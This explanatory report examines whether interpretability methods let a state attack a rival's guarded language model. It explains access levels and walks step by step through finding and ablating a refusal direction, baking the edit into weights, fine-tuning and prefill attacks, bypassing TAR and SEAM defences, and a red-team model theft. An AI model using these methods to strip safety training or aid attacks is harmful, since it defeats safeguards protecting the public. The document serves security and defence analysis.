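# Whether interpretability and activation-steering attacks on a rival's AI models require access to their weights

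## What access to a model means, and what an attacker might want

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a model while it works. It has produced activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Researchers have used such edits to switch off a model's refusals, among other things, and have published their methods. A state that has read all of these papers may have a rival that runs a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on guarded servers, with an interface that only lets outsiders send text and get text back. The question is whether reading the papers lets the first state do anything to the rival's model that it could not have done anyway.

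Security researchers routinely assume that an attacker knows this much. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a test of defences for language models, gave its attackers plenty of computing power and assumed that they knew how the system worked, a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. The assumption is also realistic. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists adversaries who search academic papers for known weaknesses in a class of models and for existing code that exploits them. The state in the example has this knowledge but not the model, and how much lacking it matters depends on what a model consists of.

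### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Software splits a language model's input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model's calculations are mostly multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text comes in. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, stored in a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run, inspect and alter the model.

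Activations are the intermediate results of a model's calculation. They depend on the input and exist only while the calculation runs. For example, a toy model with two weights, 2 and 3, computes 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14 when given the inputs 1 and 4, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 10 when given 5 and 0. The activations are 14 and 10, and the weights are the same both times.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores its activations at each token's position as a list of several thousand numbers, or vector. This vector is called the residual stream, and dozens of layers update it in turn. Each layer computes something from the vector and those at earlier positions, then adds the result back in. If *x* is the vector before a layer and *f(x)* is the layer's contribution, the vector afterwards is *x + f(x)*. Because every layer reads the stream and adds to it, it is a convenient place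 to interfere. An experimenter can add another vector *v*, called a steering vector, multiplied by some strength *a*. The stream then becomes *x + f(x) + av*, and every later layer works from the altered numbers. Experimenters can also remove something from the stream, and they stopped models from refusing by removing a single "refusal direction".

Reading and changing activations both happen in the middle of the model's calculation. Someone who has the weights can recompute every activation for any text, stop at any layer and change the activations there. Someone who has only the interface can choose the input and read the output. They can still affect the activations, which all depend on the input, but only through the words they choose. Much of the later disagreement is about how much they can do this way.

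### A ladder of access

Attackers can have more or less of a model, and four levels are worth keeping apart.

| Rung | What the attacker has | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs only: the attacker sends inputs and reads replies | Black-box |
| 2 | Outputs and a little more, such as token probabilities or a service for fine-tuning (training the model further on the customer's examples) | Grey-box |
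| 3 | A copy of the weights, on the attacker's own machines | White-box |
| 4 | Power to alter the running copy, the one the owner operates | None in general use |

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them for outside auditors, who face the same problem as attackers. Black-box access means designing inputs, sending them to the model and analysing the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its next token. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in each number would change the output) and the ability to fine-tune.

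Some papers use these terms differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* has a setting called "black-box with logits", logits being the raw scores behind the token probabilities, while *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on prompts and defences against them, lists logits among the things a white-box model may expose. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls an attack grey-box if the attacker can observe the model's responses, which most writers would call black-box. Papers also disagree about fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes it in grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues exclude it. A study's description of its set-up is therefore a better guide to what access the attacker had than the label it gives the attack.

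Discussions of stolen models often skip the difference between copying a model's weights and tampering with the model its owner runs. A thief who copies the weights has a second, initially identical model. The thief can steer it, retrain it or strip out its refusals without affecting the original, which still runs on its owner's servers. Copying the weights requires only read access, but to steer the original, an attacker would need write access to change the computation on those servers or the weights in the files they load.

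Common definitions blur the difference between having a copy of a model and having access to the one its owner runs. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a white-box attacker as someone with complete knowledge of the model and unrestricted access to its operating environment, but its typical case is a downloadable model, which runs on the attacker's own computer. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, writes that adversaries who steal weights gain access to a model's core capabilities "for manipulation". They can manipulate the stolen copy, but doing so doesn't change the original. The US Congress distinguished theft from sabotage in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The section orders the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance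 against "theft or sabotage" of advanced AI by hostile states.

A stolen copy of a model can help an attacker prepare an attack on the original. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* describes adversaries who take a copy so they can prepare and test inputs offline, where the owner is unlikely to notice. *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* records an exercise in which a red team, meaning security staff who play the attacker, did this. The team got into the network with a valid account, found the target model's file and training data, and copied both out. It used the copy offline to build inputs that would evade the model, then attacked the live model by sending it input through an exposed interface.

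A developer could let an outsider, such as an auditor, read and edit a model's activations without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on a model that stays on the owner's machines but cannot copy the weights. Strictly speaking, then, steering requires only access to the activations, though outsiders ordinarily get it by possessing the weights. The distinction has little practical importance for a state facing a guarded rival, since the rival has no reason to offer such access.

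### Three things an attacker might want

An attacker's first possible aim is to use their own copy of the model to get help it was trained to refuse, such as answers to questions about making weapons. This requires the third rung, since the attacker must hold a copy, whether stolen or openly released. The published steering methods apply directly to that copy. The developer cannot patch or monitor a model on somebody else's hardware, and the developer's own service is unaffected.

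An attacker without a copy may want the same help from the rival's hosted model, which requires only the lowest rung of access. The attacker would use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, defines a jailbreak similarly, as a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's outputs. It classifies jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", a category added for generative AI. The attacker wants the model to work well for a user its owner would have refused to serve.

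The third aim is to make the rival's system fail. Vassilev and colleagues class this separately, as an "integrity violation" when the system misperforms against its intended objectives and as an "availability breakdown" when users cannot get timely results. Military writers have imagined many such cases. Alhajjar's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), an essay for NATO's air power centre, describes an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief, describes a pattern painted on military vehicles that makes a drone misidentify them as civilian infrastructure. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, corrupted training data causes a logistics tool to give critical supplies the lowest priority.

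How much access this takes depends on the method. To make the system fail by steering it, the attacker needs the fourth rung. An intruder with that much access to the rival's servers could also shut them down or replace the model, so the advantage of steering would be that the system still seems to work.

Fooling the system through its inputs can take even less access than the first rung of the ladder, because the attacker need not see any replies. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the US Army Cyber Institute, calls this position the "hidden box": the adversary has no direct access to the model and works from assumptions about its training or behaviour. The painted vehicle is an example. For language models, the equivalent is doctoring a document or web page that the system will later read, a capability Vassilev and colleagues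 call "resource control". Such attacks need little access but a lot of guesswork. For an AI tool that helps analysts follow propaganda, Bastian expected that an adversary might find it difficult even to build a stand-in for the model. Poisoning the training data, as in the logistics example, does not fit on the ladder because it happens before there is a finished model to access.

### What counts as counter-AI

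Only this last aim is counter-AI in the strict sense, which means action intended to make an adversary's AI system fail or mislead its owner. Bastian's briefing uses similar terms to describe adversarial AI, the techniques that counter-AI defences are meant to stop, as methods to "degrade, deny, deceive, and/or manipulate" AI systems.

Official usage is wider than the strict sense. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*) defines "counter-artificial intelligence" as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate one, in order to subvert its "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality covers the theft of weights, so a spy who copied a model without interfering with the original would fall under the statute but outside the strict sense. The same section gave the NSA a centre to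 write guidance against such techniques, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center* ("super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI). It describes its job as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", of which strict counter-AI covers the learning and the doing. The Cipher Brief's contributor extends the term further, to include defending one's own systems.

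DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, the page for a US military research programme called SABER, reported that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risk to AI on the battlefield was largely unknown. The programme is assembling a red team to investigate. According to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the team will get different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, to measure how much each level of access helps.

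Defence specialists do not seem to expect attacks on activations. When Kunertova asked experts what an adversary would most probably do to NATO's military AI, they named blinding sensors, feeding the algorithms misinformation, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. The first three need no access to the model, though spying could give the attacker a copy of the weights. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece urging the United States to go on the offensive, lists language models among its targets, but the method it proposes is polluting them.

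### Two views of the barrier

There are two opposing positions on the opening case. The first is that the access barrier makes interpretability findings nearly harmless to closed systems, because nobody can read or edit the activations of a model they can only send text to. The second is that surrogates and leaked weights let an attacker use the findings anyway, by studying a model it has (a surrogate) and applying what it learns to the one it doesn't have.

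Casper and colleagues give the clearest support for the first position. Their table of techniques and the access each requires lists both mechanistic interpretability and attacks on a model's internal state as impossible with black-box or ordinary grey-box access. But it also lists transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on one model and uses on another, as requiring only queries. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a feasible route to attacking closed ones. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection* comes closest to the state in the example, since its attack uses a surrogate model's activations to guide how prompts are written and extracts nothing from the target.

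Neither side thinks the state can insert a steering vector through a chat window. They disagree about whether the state can use what it learns from one model's activations to write an input that works on another, and whether that input would work better than one a patient person would find by trial and error.

It has long been known that attacks developed on one image-recognition model can work on another. Bastian reports a test in which one face-matching network served as the deployed system and a network of a different design served as the attacker's stand-in. The experimenters altered photographs to fool the stand-in, then showed them to the other network. Across 100,000 image pairs, the alterations substantially reduced its performance, even though the two networks had been trained on different photographs. But all the training photographs came from a single public collection, and both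 networks did the same narrow task, so the stand-in resembled its target more closely than a foreign state could count on.

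## Experiments on models whose weights the attacker holds

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that editing activations can switch off a model's refusals. The researchers worked with 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They therefore had access to the models' weights, which a state facing a guarded rival lacks. Each of the few steps in their method depends on that access.

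### Finding the refusal direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, recording the residual stream at the end of each request, just before the reply began. They then averaged the vectors within each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Averaging mostly cancels differences in topic, length and wording within each group, so the subtraction leaves what sets the two groups apart.

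In a toy model whose residual stream has three numbers instead of several thousand, two harmful requests might produce the vectors (4, 6, 1) and (6, 6, 3), and two harmless ones (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2). The harmful vectors average (5, 6, 2) and the harmless ones (2, 2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Dividing by this length gives the toy model's refusal direction, *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

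A real model yields a different candidate direction at every layer and at several positions in the text. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further requests. They kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most, as long as adding it caused refusals and removing it barely affected responses to harmless requests. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

### Removing it

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction. If *h* is the residual stream at some position, the edited vector is

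*h′* = *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*)

The dot product *r*·*h* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, which measures how far *h* extends along *r*. If a new harmful request gives *h* = (4, 7, 3), then *r*·*h* = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 + 0 × 3 = 8, and the edited vector is (4, 7, 3) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6, 3). Its dot product with *r* is 0, so nothing is left along the refusal direction. A harmless request with *h* = (2, 1, 5) extends only 2 along *r*, so it changes much less, to (0.8, −0.6, 5).

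Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position, because later layers can write it back into the residual stream after a single edit.

They tested the models on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and scored the replies in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that a separate classifier model judges harmless. Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of the instructions. Removing the direction lowered both scores across the 13 models. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

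The two scores differ because a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 agreed to help but then explained that the Earth is round. An edited model could also still recite its old refusal when asked to, so the edit does not simply block certain phrases.

On a second test set, HarmBench, the edit succeeded on 78% to 84% of 159 harmful requests in the Qwen models. In the Llama 2 models, it succeeded on 4% to 23% with the system prompt (the instructions an operator puts before every conversation) and 61% to 80% without it. Someone who runs their own copy controls the system prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones here.

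The edit did little damage to other abilities. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average, though the 7-billion-weight Qwen lost six points on a test of school mathematics. But all 13 models lost between 1 and 6 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When given a question based on the premise that the government hides the truth about alien ships, the original Llama 3 corrected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons for the supposed cover-up.

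Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists, and think there are probably better ways to extract it. They don't claim to know what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. They caution that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### Adding a vector instead

Most activation steering adds a vector to the stream. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which also starts from a difference of averages. The experimenter collects examples with and without some behaviour, such as flattery, subtracts one group's average activation from the other's to get the steering vector *v*, and adds *v* at a chosen layer.

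In the toy model, *v* is the original difference, (3, 4, 0). Adding it once to the harmless request (2, 1, 5) gives (5, 5, 5), whose component along *r* is 7, close to the harmful average of 7.8. A model in that state should refuse the harmless request, and real models do refuse such requests when the vector is added. When Arditi and colleagues added it to a Gemma model, the model's reply declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

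Subtracting the vector works against refusals about as well as ablation does, but it disturbs the model more because it moves every request by the same amount. With the toy numbers, the harmful request drops from 8 to 3 along *r*, and the harmless one drops from 2 to −3, which is lower than either of the harmless examples. Ablation takes both to 0.

Steering vectors are also unreliable. Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the standard recipe pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. In their own experiments on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they traced much of the trouble to a part of the vector, 1% to 5% of its squared length, that lies along directions in which tiny changes have large and erratic effects. Removing this part improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. They found those directions by computing how the output responds to small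 changes in the activations, which again requires the weights.

### Writing the edit into the weights

Ablation as described so far requires special software that intervenes each time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a single change to the weights has exactly the same effect. Each layer adds its contribution to the stream by multiplying some input *t* by a matrix of weights *W*. Replacing *W* with

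*W′* = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*)

removes the refusal direction from everything the matrix can produce. (The term *r*ᵀ*W* is the dot product of *r* with each column of *W*.)

In the toy model, *W* is a single column, (1, 3, 2), and the input is 2. The layer then contributes (2, 6, 4), which has a component of 6 along *r*. Ablation removes that component, leaving (2, 6, 4) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.6, 1.2, 4). Editing the weights first gives the same answer. The column has a component of 3 along *r*, so the edit changes it to (1, 3, 2) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6, 2), and multiplying that by 2 gives (−1.6, 1.2, 4).

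The same holds for a whole model if the attacker edits every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into the first vector. The stream then starts with no component along *r*, and no layer can add one. The edited model is stored in ordinary model files, runs on ordinary software, and no longer refuses.

| Step | What the attacker does | Access needed | Which copy it changes |
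|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the direction | Reads activations for a few hundred requests, then tests candidates by editing activations | The weights | None |
| Applying it | Edits activations at every layer whenever the model runs | The weights, on a machine the attacker controls | The attacker's, while the edit is on |
| Baking it in | Rewrites the matrices that feed the residual stream | The weights, in files the attacker can alter | The attacker's, permanently |

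Someone who can only exchange text with a model can't take any of these steps. Stealing a copy of the weights would make them all possible, but the owner's system would still refuse requests as before. Arditi and colleagues call the need for weights an "obvious limitation" of their method compared with jailbreak prompts.

### More than one direction

Later work has complicated the claim in the paper's title. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others had nothing to do with safety, such as declining a question that is too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly different, with pairs typically scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

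Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how they refused, which ranged from moral disapproval to terse confusion.

Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing the direction for one kind of refusal often left the other kinds intact, and in Gemma 2 this never undid more than 14% of refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 81% in Gemma 2, 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. How well one direction works therefore depends heavily on the requests used to compute it. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from several collections, which probably helped.

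Other studies have found structures more complicated than a single refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 for "cones" of refusal directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions, and each mixture must work as a refusal direction by itself. The paper found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested. In small Qwen models, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) could predict refusal from the activations as a whole but found no single direction that controlled it. It did find one in SmolLM2, another small model.

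A more complicated refusal structure doesn't by itself protect a model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed the main refusal direction from each of four ordinary models, and attack success rates rose sharply in all four. Any other refusal directions in those models did not make up for the loss.

Coalson and Hong then trained models so that other directions would still produce refusals when some were removed. They found a refusal direction, removed it, trained the model to refuse without it, and repeated the process ten times, each time removing all the directions found so far. In the resulting version of Llama 3, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When they instead removed only the latest direction in each round of training, removing all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97%. The training also reduced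 the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered, from 98% to 92%. The 1% figure covers only the ten directions found during training, and an attacker with the finished weights could look for more.

The most recent test suggests that the original edit is now weak, but that refusals have not become uniformly harder to remove. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied several edits to older and newer models from the same families, using 972 harmful requests and an automatic judge. "Abliteration" is the informal name for removing refusals by editing weights. The table gives the percentage of requests that four newer models still refused.

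| Model | Unedited | Original edit | Refined single direction | Four directions | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90 | 74 | 14 | 38 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 | 90 | 40 | 68 | 1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84 | 68 | 65 | 42 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74 | 28 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Olmo was the only model in which removing four directions worked better than removing one. In the other three, a more careful edit of a single direction left fewer refusals than removing four. This suggests that spreading refusal over several directions may not be why those three resisted the original edit.

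The models' design explains part of the resistance. Gemma and Olmo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so some of the deleted direction gets back in, and editing weights is no longer exactly equivalent to editing activations. When Young corrected for this in Gemma 4, refusals fell by another 20 percentage points, but the model's average score on ability tests fell by 21.

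The original edit also gave weak results on older models. In Young's set-up, it left a Qwen model from 2024 refusing 47% of requests and a Gemma model from the same year refusing 74%. Young limited each search to 100 trials and capped how far an edit could change the model's responses to harmless requests. A determined attacker would not have to keep either limit. Somebody else published an edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B that refused only 1.4% of the requests.

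The last column of the table is the most relevant to the value of interpretability. The method there adjusts weight matrices until their outputs for harmful requests resemble their outputs for harmless ones, without identifying a refusal direction. It left the fewest refusals in Gemma and Olmo. It still uses a comparison of activations on the two kinds of request, but it doesn't depend on any theory of how the model represents refusal.

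### What holders of weights could already do

Attackers with the weights could already remove refusals before anyone had found a refusal direction, by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Arditi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with using the refusal direction on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The loss figures in the table measure how badly a model predicts a text, so an increase is a sign of damage. The last column uses replies that the original model wrote to harmless requests.

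| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on web text | Loss on the original's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Direction removed | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Vector subtracted | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.469 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.382 | 0.273 |

Fine-tuning removed refusals at least as thoroughly as removing the direction did, and more of the resulting replies were harmful. Removing the direction changed the model's ordinary behaviour less, though neither method damaged it much by these measures.

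Fine-tuning takes more labour than directional ablation, though both need little computing. Directional ablation requires harmful requests but no answers to them, and the computing for a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, but the researchers first had to assemble 243 harmful requests with compliant answers, which they got by sampling a more permissive open model and filtering the results. The extra labour matters to a hobbyist but would hardly hinder a state that has managed to steal a rival's model.

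Fine-tuning can also require less access than directional ablation. Where a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, an attacker needs only the second rung of the ladder, whereas every step of directional ablation needs at least the third.

A third option, which needs neither training nor interpretability, is for whoever runs the model to write the first few words of its reply and let it continue from there. This alone cut refusals in Kwon's smallest Qwen model from 100% to 3%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a much smaller effect on an 8-billion-weight Llama, where the attack success rate rose from 13% to 20%.

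Given these alternatives, Arditi and colleagues judged the risk of publishing to be small. They conceded that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open weights, but wrote that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models". Their comparison supports this, since fine-tuning gave an attacker the same result with a little more work. The attacker's gain from either method also depends on what the model knows. Young cites an experiment in which removing a direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

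The judgement is harder to defend for models whose developers have protected them against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested two such safeguards, TAR and SEAM, on the 8-billion-weight Llama. TAR trains a model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks, while SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Neither was designed to resist directional ablation. On one set of harmful requests, ablation raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% under SEAM and from 5% to 26% under TAR, compared with 13% to 85% in the unprotected model.

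These rates overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. A variant picked at random succeeded only 4% or 5% of the time. But an attacker who has a copy of the model can try as many variants as they like, and ten variants chosen by testing them on other requests recovered most of the effect under SEAM and more than half of it under TAR.

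Here, interpretability let attackers who held the weights get round a defence against the older method, fine-tuning, with few resources. Kuo and colleagues report that earlier work had already beaten such safeguards with trivial changes to the fine-tuning itself.

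## Whether a prompt can do what a steering vector does

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under assumptions most language models roughly meet, there is almost certainly no text that puts a model in the same state as a steering vector would, even though an attacker's text does affect the model's activations. They conclude that success in steering a model is not evidence that prompts could make it misbehave in the same way.

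The theorem is about identical internal states, though, and an attacker needs only similar behaviour.

### Why prompts miss steered states

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts of a given length is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. At a given layer, each prompt produces one residual stream vector at its last position, which is a single point in activation space. That space is continuous, and a finite set of points takes up none of its volume, so a point picked at random would miss them all with probability 1.

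Experimenters calculate real steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random, so a vector could conceivably lead from the state of one prompt exactly to the state of another. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues extended a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that two different prompts almost surely never put a model in the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts that did.

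Both proofs treat activations as functions of the model's weights. With the usual smooth components, these functions are "real-analytic", meaning that a power series gives their exact value near any point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The squared distance between a steered state and the state that a given prompt produces is one such function. If even one choice of weights makes this distance greater than zero, the choices that make it zero have no volume, and randomly drawn weights will almost surely not be among them.

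Suppose a toy model has one weight, *w*, and only four possible prompts, which produce the activations *w*, *w*², *w*³ and *w*⁴. An experimenter subtracts the fourth activation from the third to get a steering vector, then adds it to the first, which gives *w* + *w*³ − *w*⁴. If *w* is 2, the steered activation is 2 + 8 − 16 = −6, while the four prompts produce 2, 4, 8 and 16. This one example is enough to show that a prompt can produce the steered activation only at isolated values of *w*. Solving the equations shows that those values are 0 and 1.

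Mishra and colleagues prove the result for three kinds of steering vector. The first is random, and the second is the standard kind, a difference between two averages. An adversary chooses the third so that adding it to one prompt's state at one position gives exactly another prompt's state. The two states then match at that position but almost surely differ at the next.

The result also holds for trained weights, although they are not random either. Training starts from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot squeeze the possible weights into a set with zero volume.

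The proofs leave some gaps. The version for standard steering vectors assumes that there is no position at which all the prompts used to compute the vector have the same token. Prompts in chat format break this assumption because they share a template, although a small change to the proof would probably fix this. All three versions cover only the addition of a fixed vector. They do not cover directional ablation, which removes a different amount from each activation, though a similar argument would probably work there too.

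Rounding is a more basic problem, because real computers store activations with limited precision. A residual stream of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, and specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more 2,000-token prompts than states that one position can be in, so some prompts must share a state. But *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no shared states in large sets of prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues exclude such rounding from their theorem, but they got similar experimental results with a 4-bit version of one model.

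### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with about a billion weights. They steered the models towards two behaviours, answering harmful requests and adopting an "evil" persona, and used ten prompts for each.

The first test used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the first position until one produces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The tokens with the closest activations usually formed the original prompt, and the models responded to that text as they would without steering. Steering had moved the activations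 away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of any other prompt.

SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original. In a second test, the researchers used a known kind of jailbreak, putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the request. The Llama model began to comply at 32 to 64 examples, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. An automatic prompt optimiser and several other methods also failed to reproduce the steered activations.

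No experiment could try every prompt, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, so the case that no match exists rests on the proof.

### The same behaviour from a different state

The test with many examples also shows why the theorem only partly reassures a model's owner. The jailbreak got Llama to answer harmful requests even though its activations were unlike the steered ones. In another test, Llama copied out a steered answer word for word when told to, and its activations still didn't match.

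This is to be expected, because whether a prompt can reach a state exactly is a separate question from what the model does in that state. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, "What is the capital of France?" and "Name France's capital" put a model in different states, but the model answers "Paris" to both. The newer theorem covers steering vectors too weak to change a single word of the output as well as ones that switch off refusals. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can get.

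Research on the shape of activation space suggests that moving activations into the right region may be enough to reproduce a steering vector's effect. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tracked how altered activations change as they pass through a model's layers. They found "basins", regions where the layers move nearby activations closer together. Artificial activations gradually behaved more like those from real text, which suggests that later layers correct small errors.

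In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, activations from refusals fell in one basin and those from compliant replies in another. When the researchers pushed only the first token of a reply to a harmless question into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the tokens after it tended to stay in that basin. They illustrated this with a couple of requests and steered towards refusal, whereas an attacker wants compliance. But if behaviour depends mostly on which basin the activations are in, a prompt could have the same effect as a steering vector without matching it exactly. Harmless requests already put the model in the compliant basin, but an attacker needs text that does so for a harmful request.

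Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked instead when steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Under certain conditions, changing the activations of one existing token gives exactly the same output from one head as adding a token to the prompt. If the activation the head works from then changes, the error grows at most in proportion to that activation's distance from a set of activations where the match stays exact. This doesn't contradict Mishra and colleagues, because it concerns one head in one layer, with everything else held fixed. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering can match a prompt's effect on a whole model this way.

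Researchers also disagree about whether prompting and steering are versions of the same thing. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both as ways of updating a model's beliefs. Steering shifts the model's starting assumptions, while examples in a prompt add evidence. Mishra and colleagues object that the two lead to different internal states. They are right about the mechanism, but the difference doesn't matter to an attacker, who only cares about the model's answer.

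Their comparison of the two kinds of attack is more useful for judging risk. They tried steering and a simple text attack on 572 harmful requests. The text attack starts the model's reply as though it had agreed to help, which not every hosted service lets users do. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Simple text attack | Steering |
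|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

The high figures without any attack suggest that the measure is crude. Still, the text attack came within seven percentage points of steering on five of the six ordinary models, so an attacker without the weights would have lost little. On the hardened model, however, steering nearly always worked and the text attack never did. Its developers had trained it to keep behaving safely when its activations were disturbed.

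That result supports the narrow claim that "white-box steered behavior does not imply black-box vulnerabilities". It doesn't show that the hardened model is safe from prompts, since the researchers tried only one simple text attack on it.

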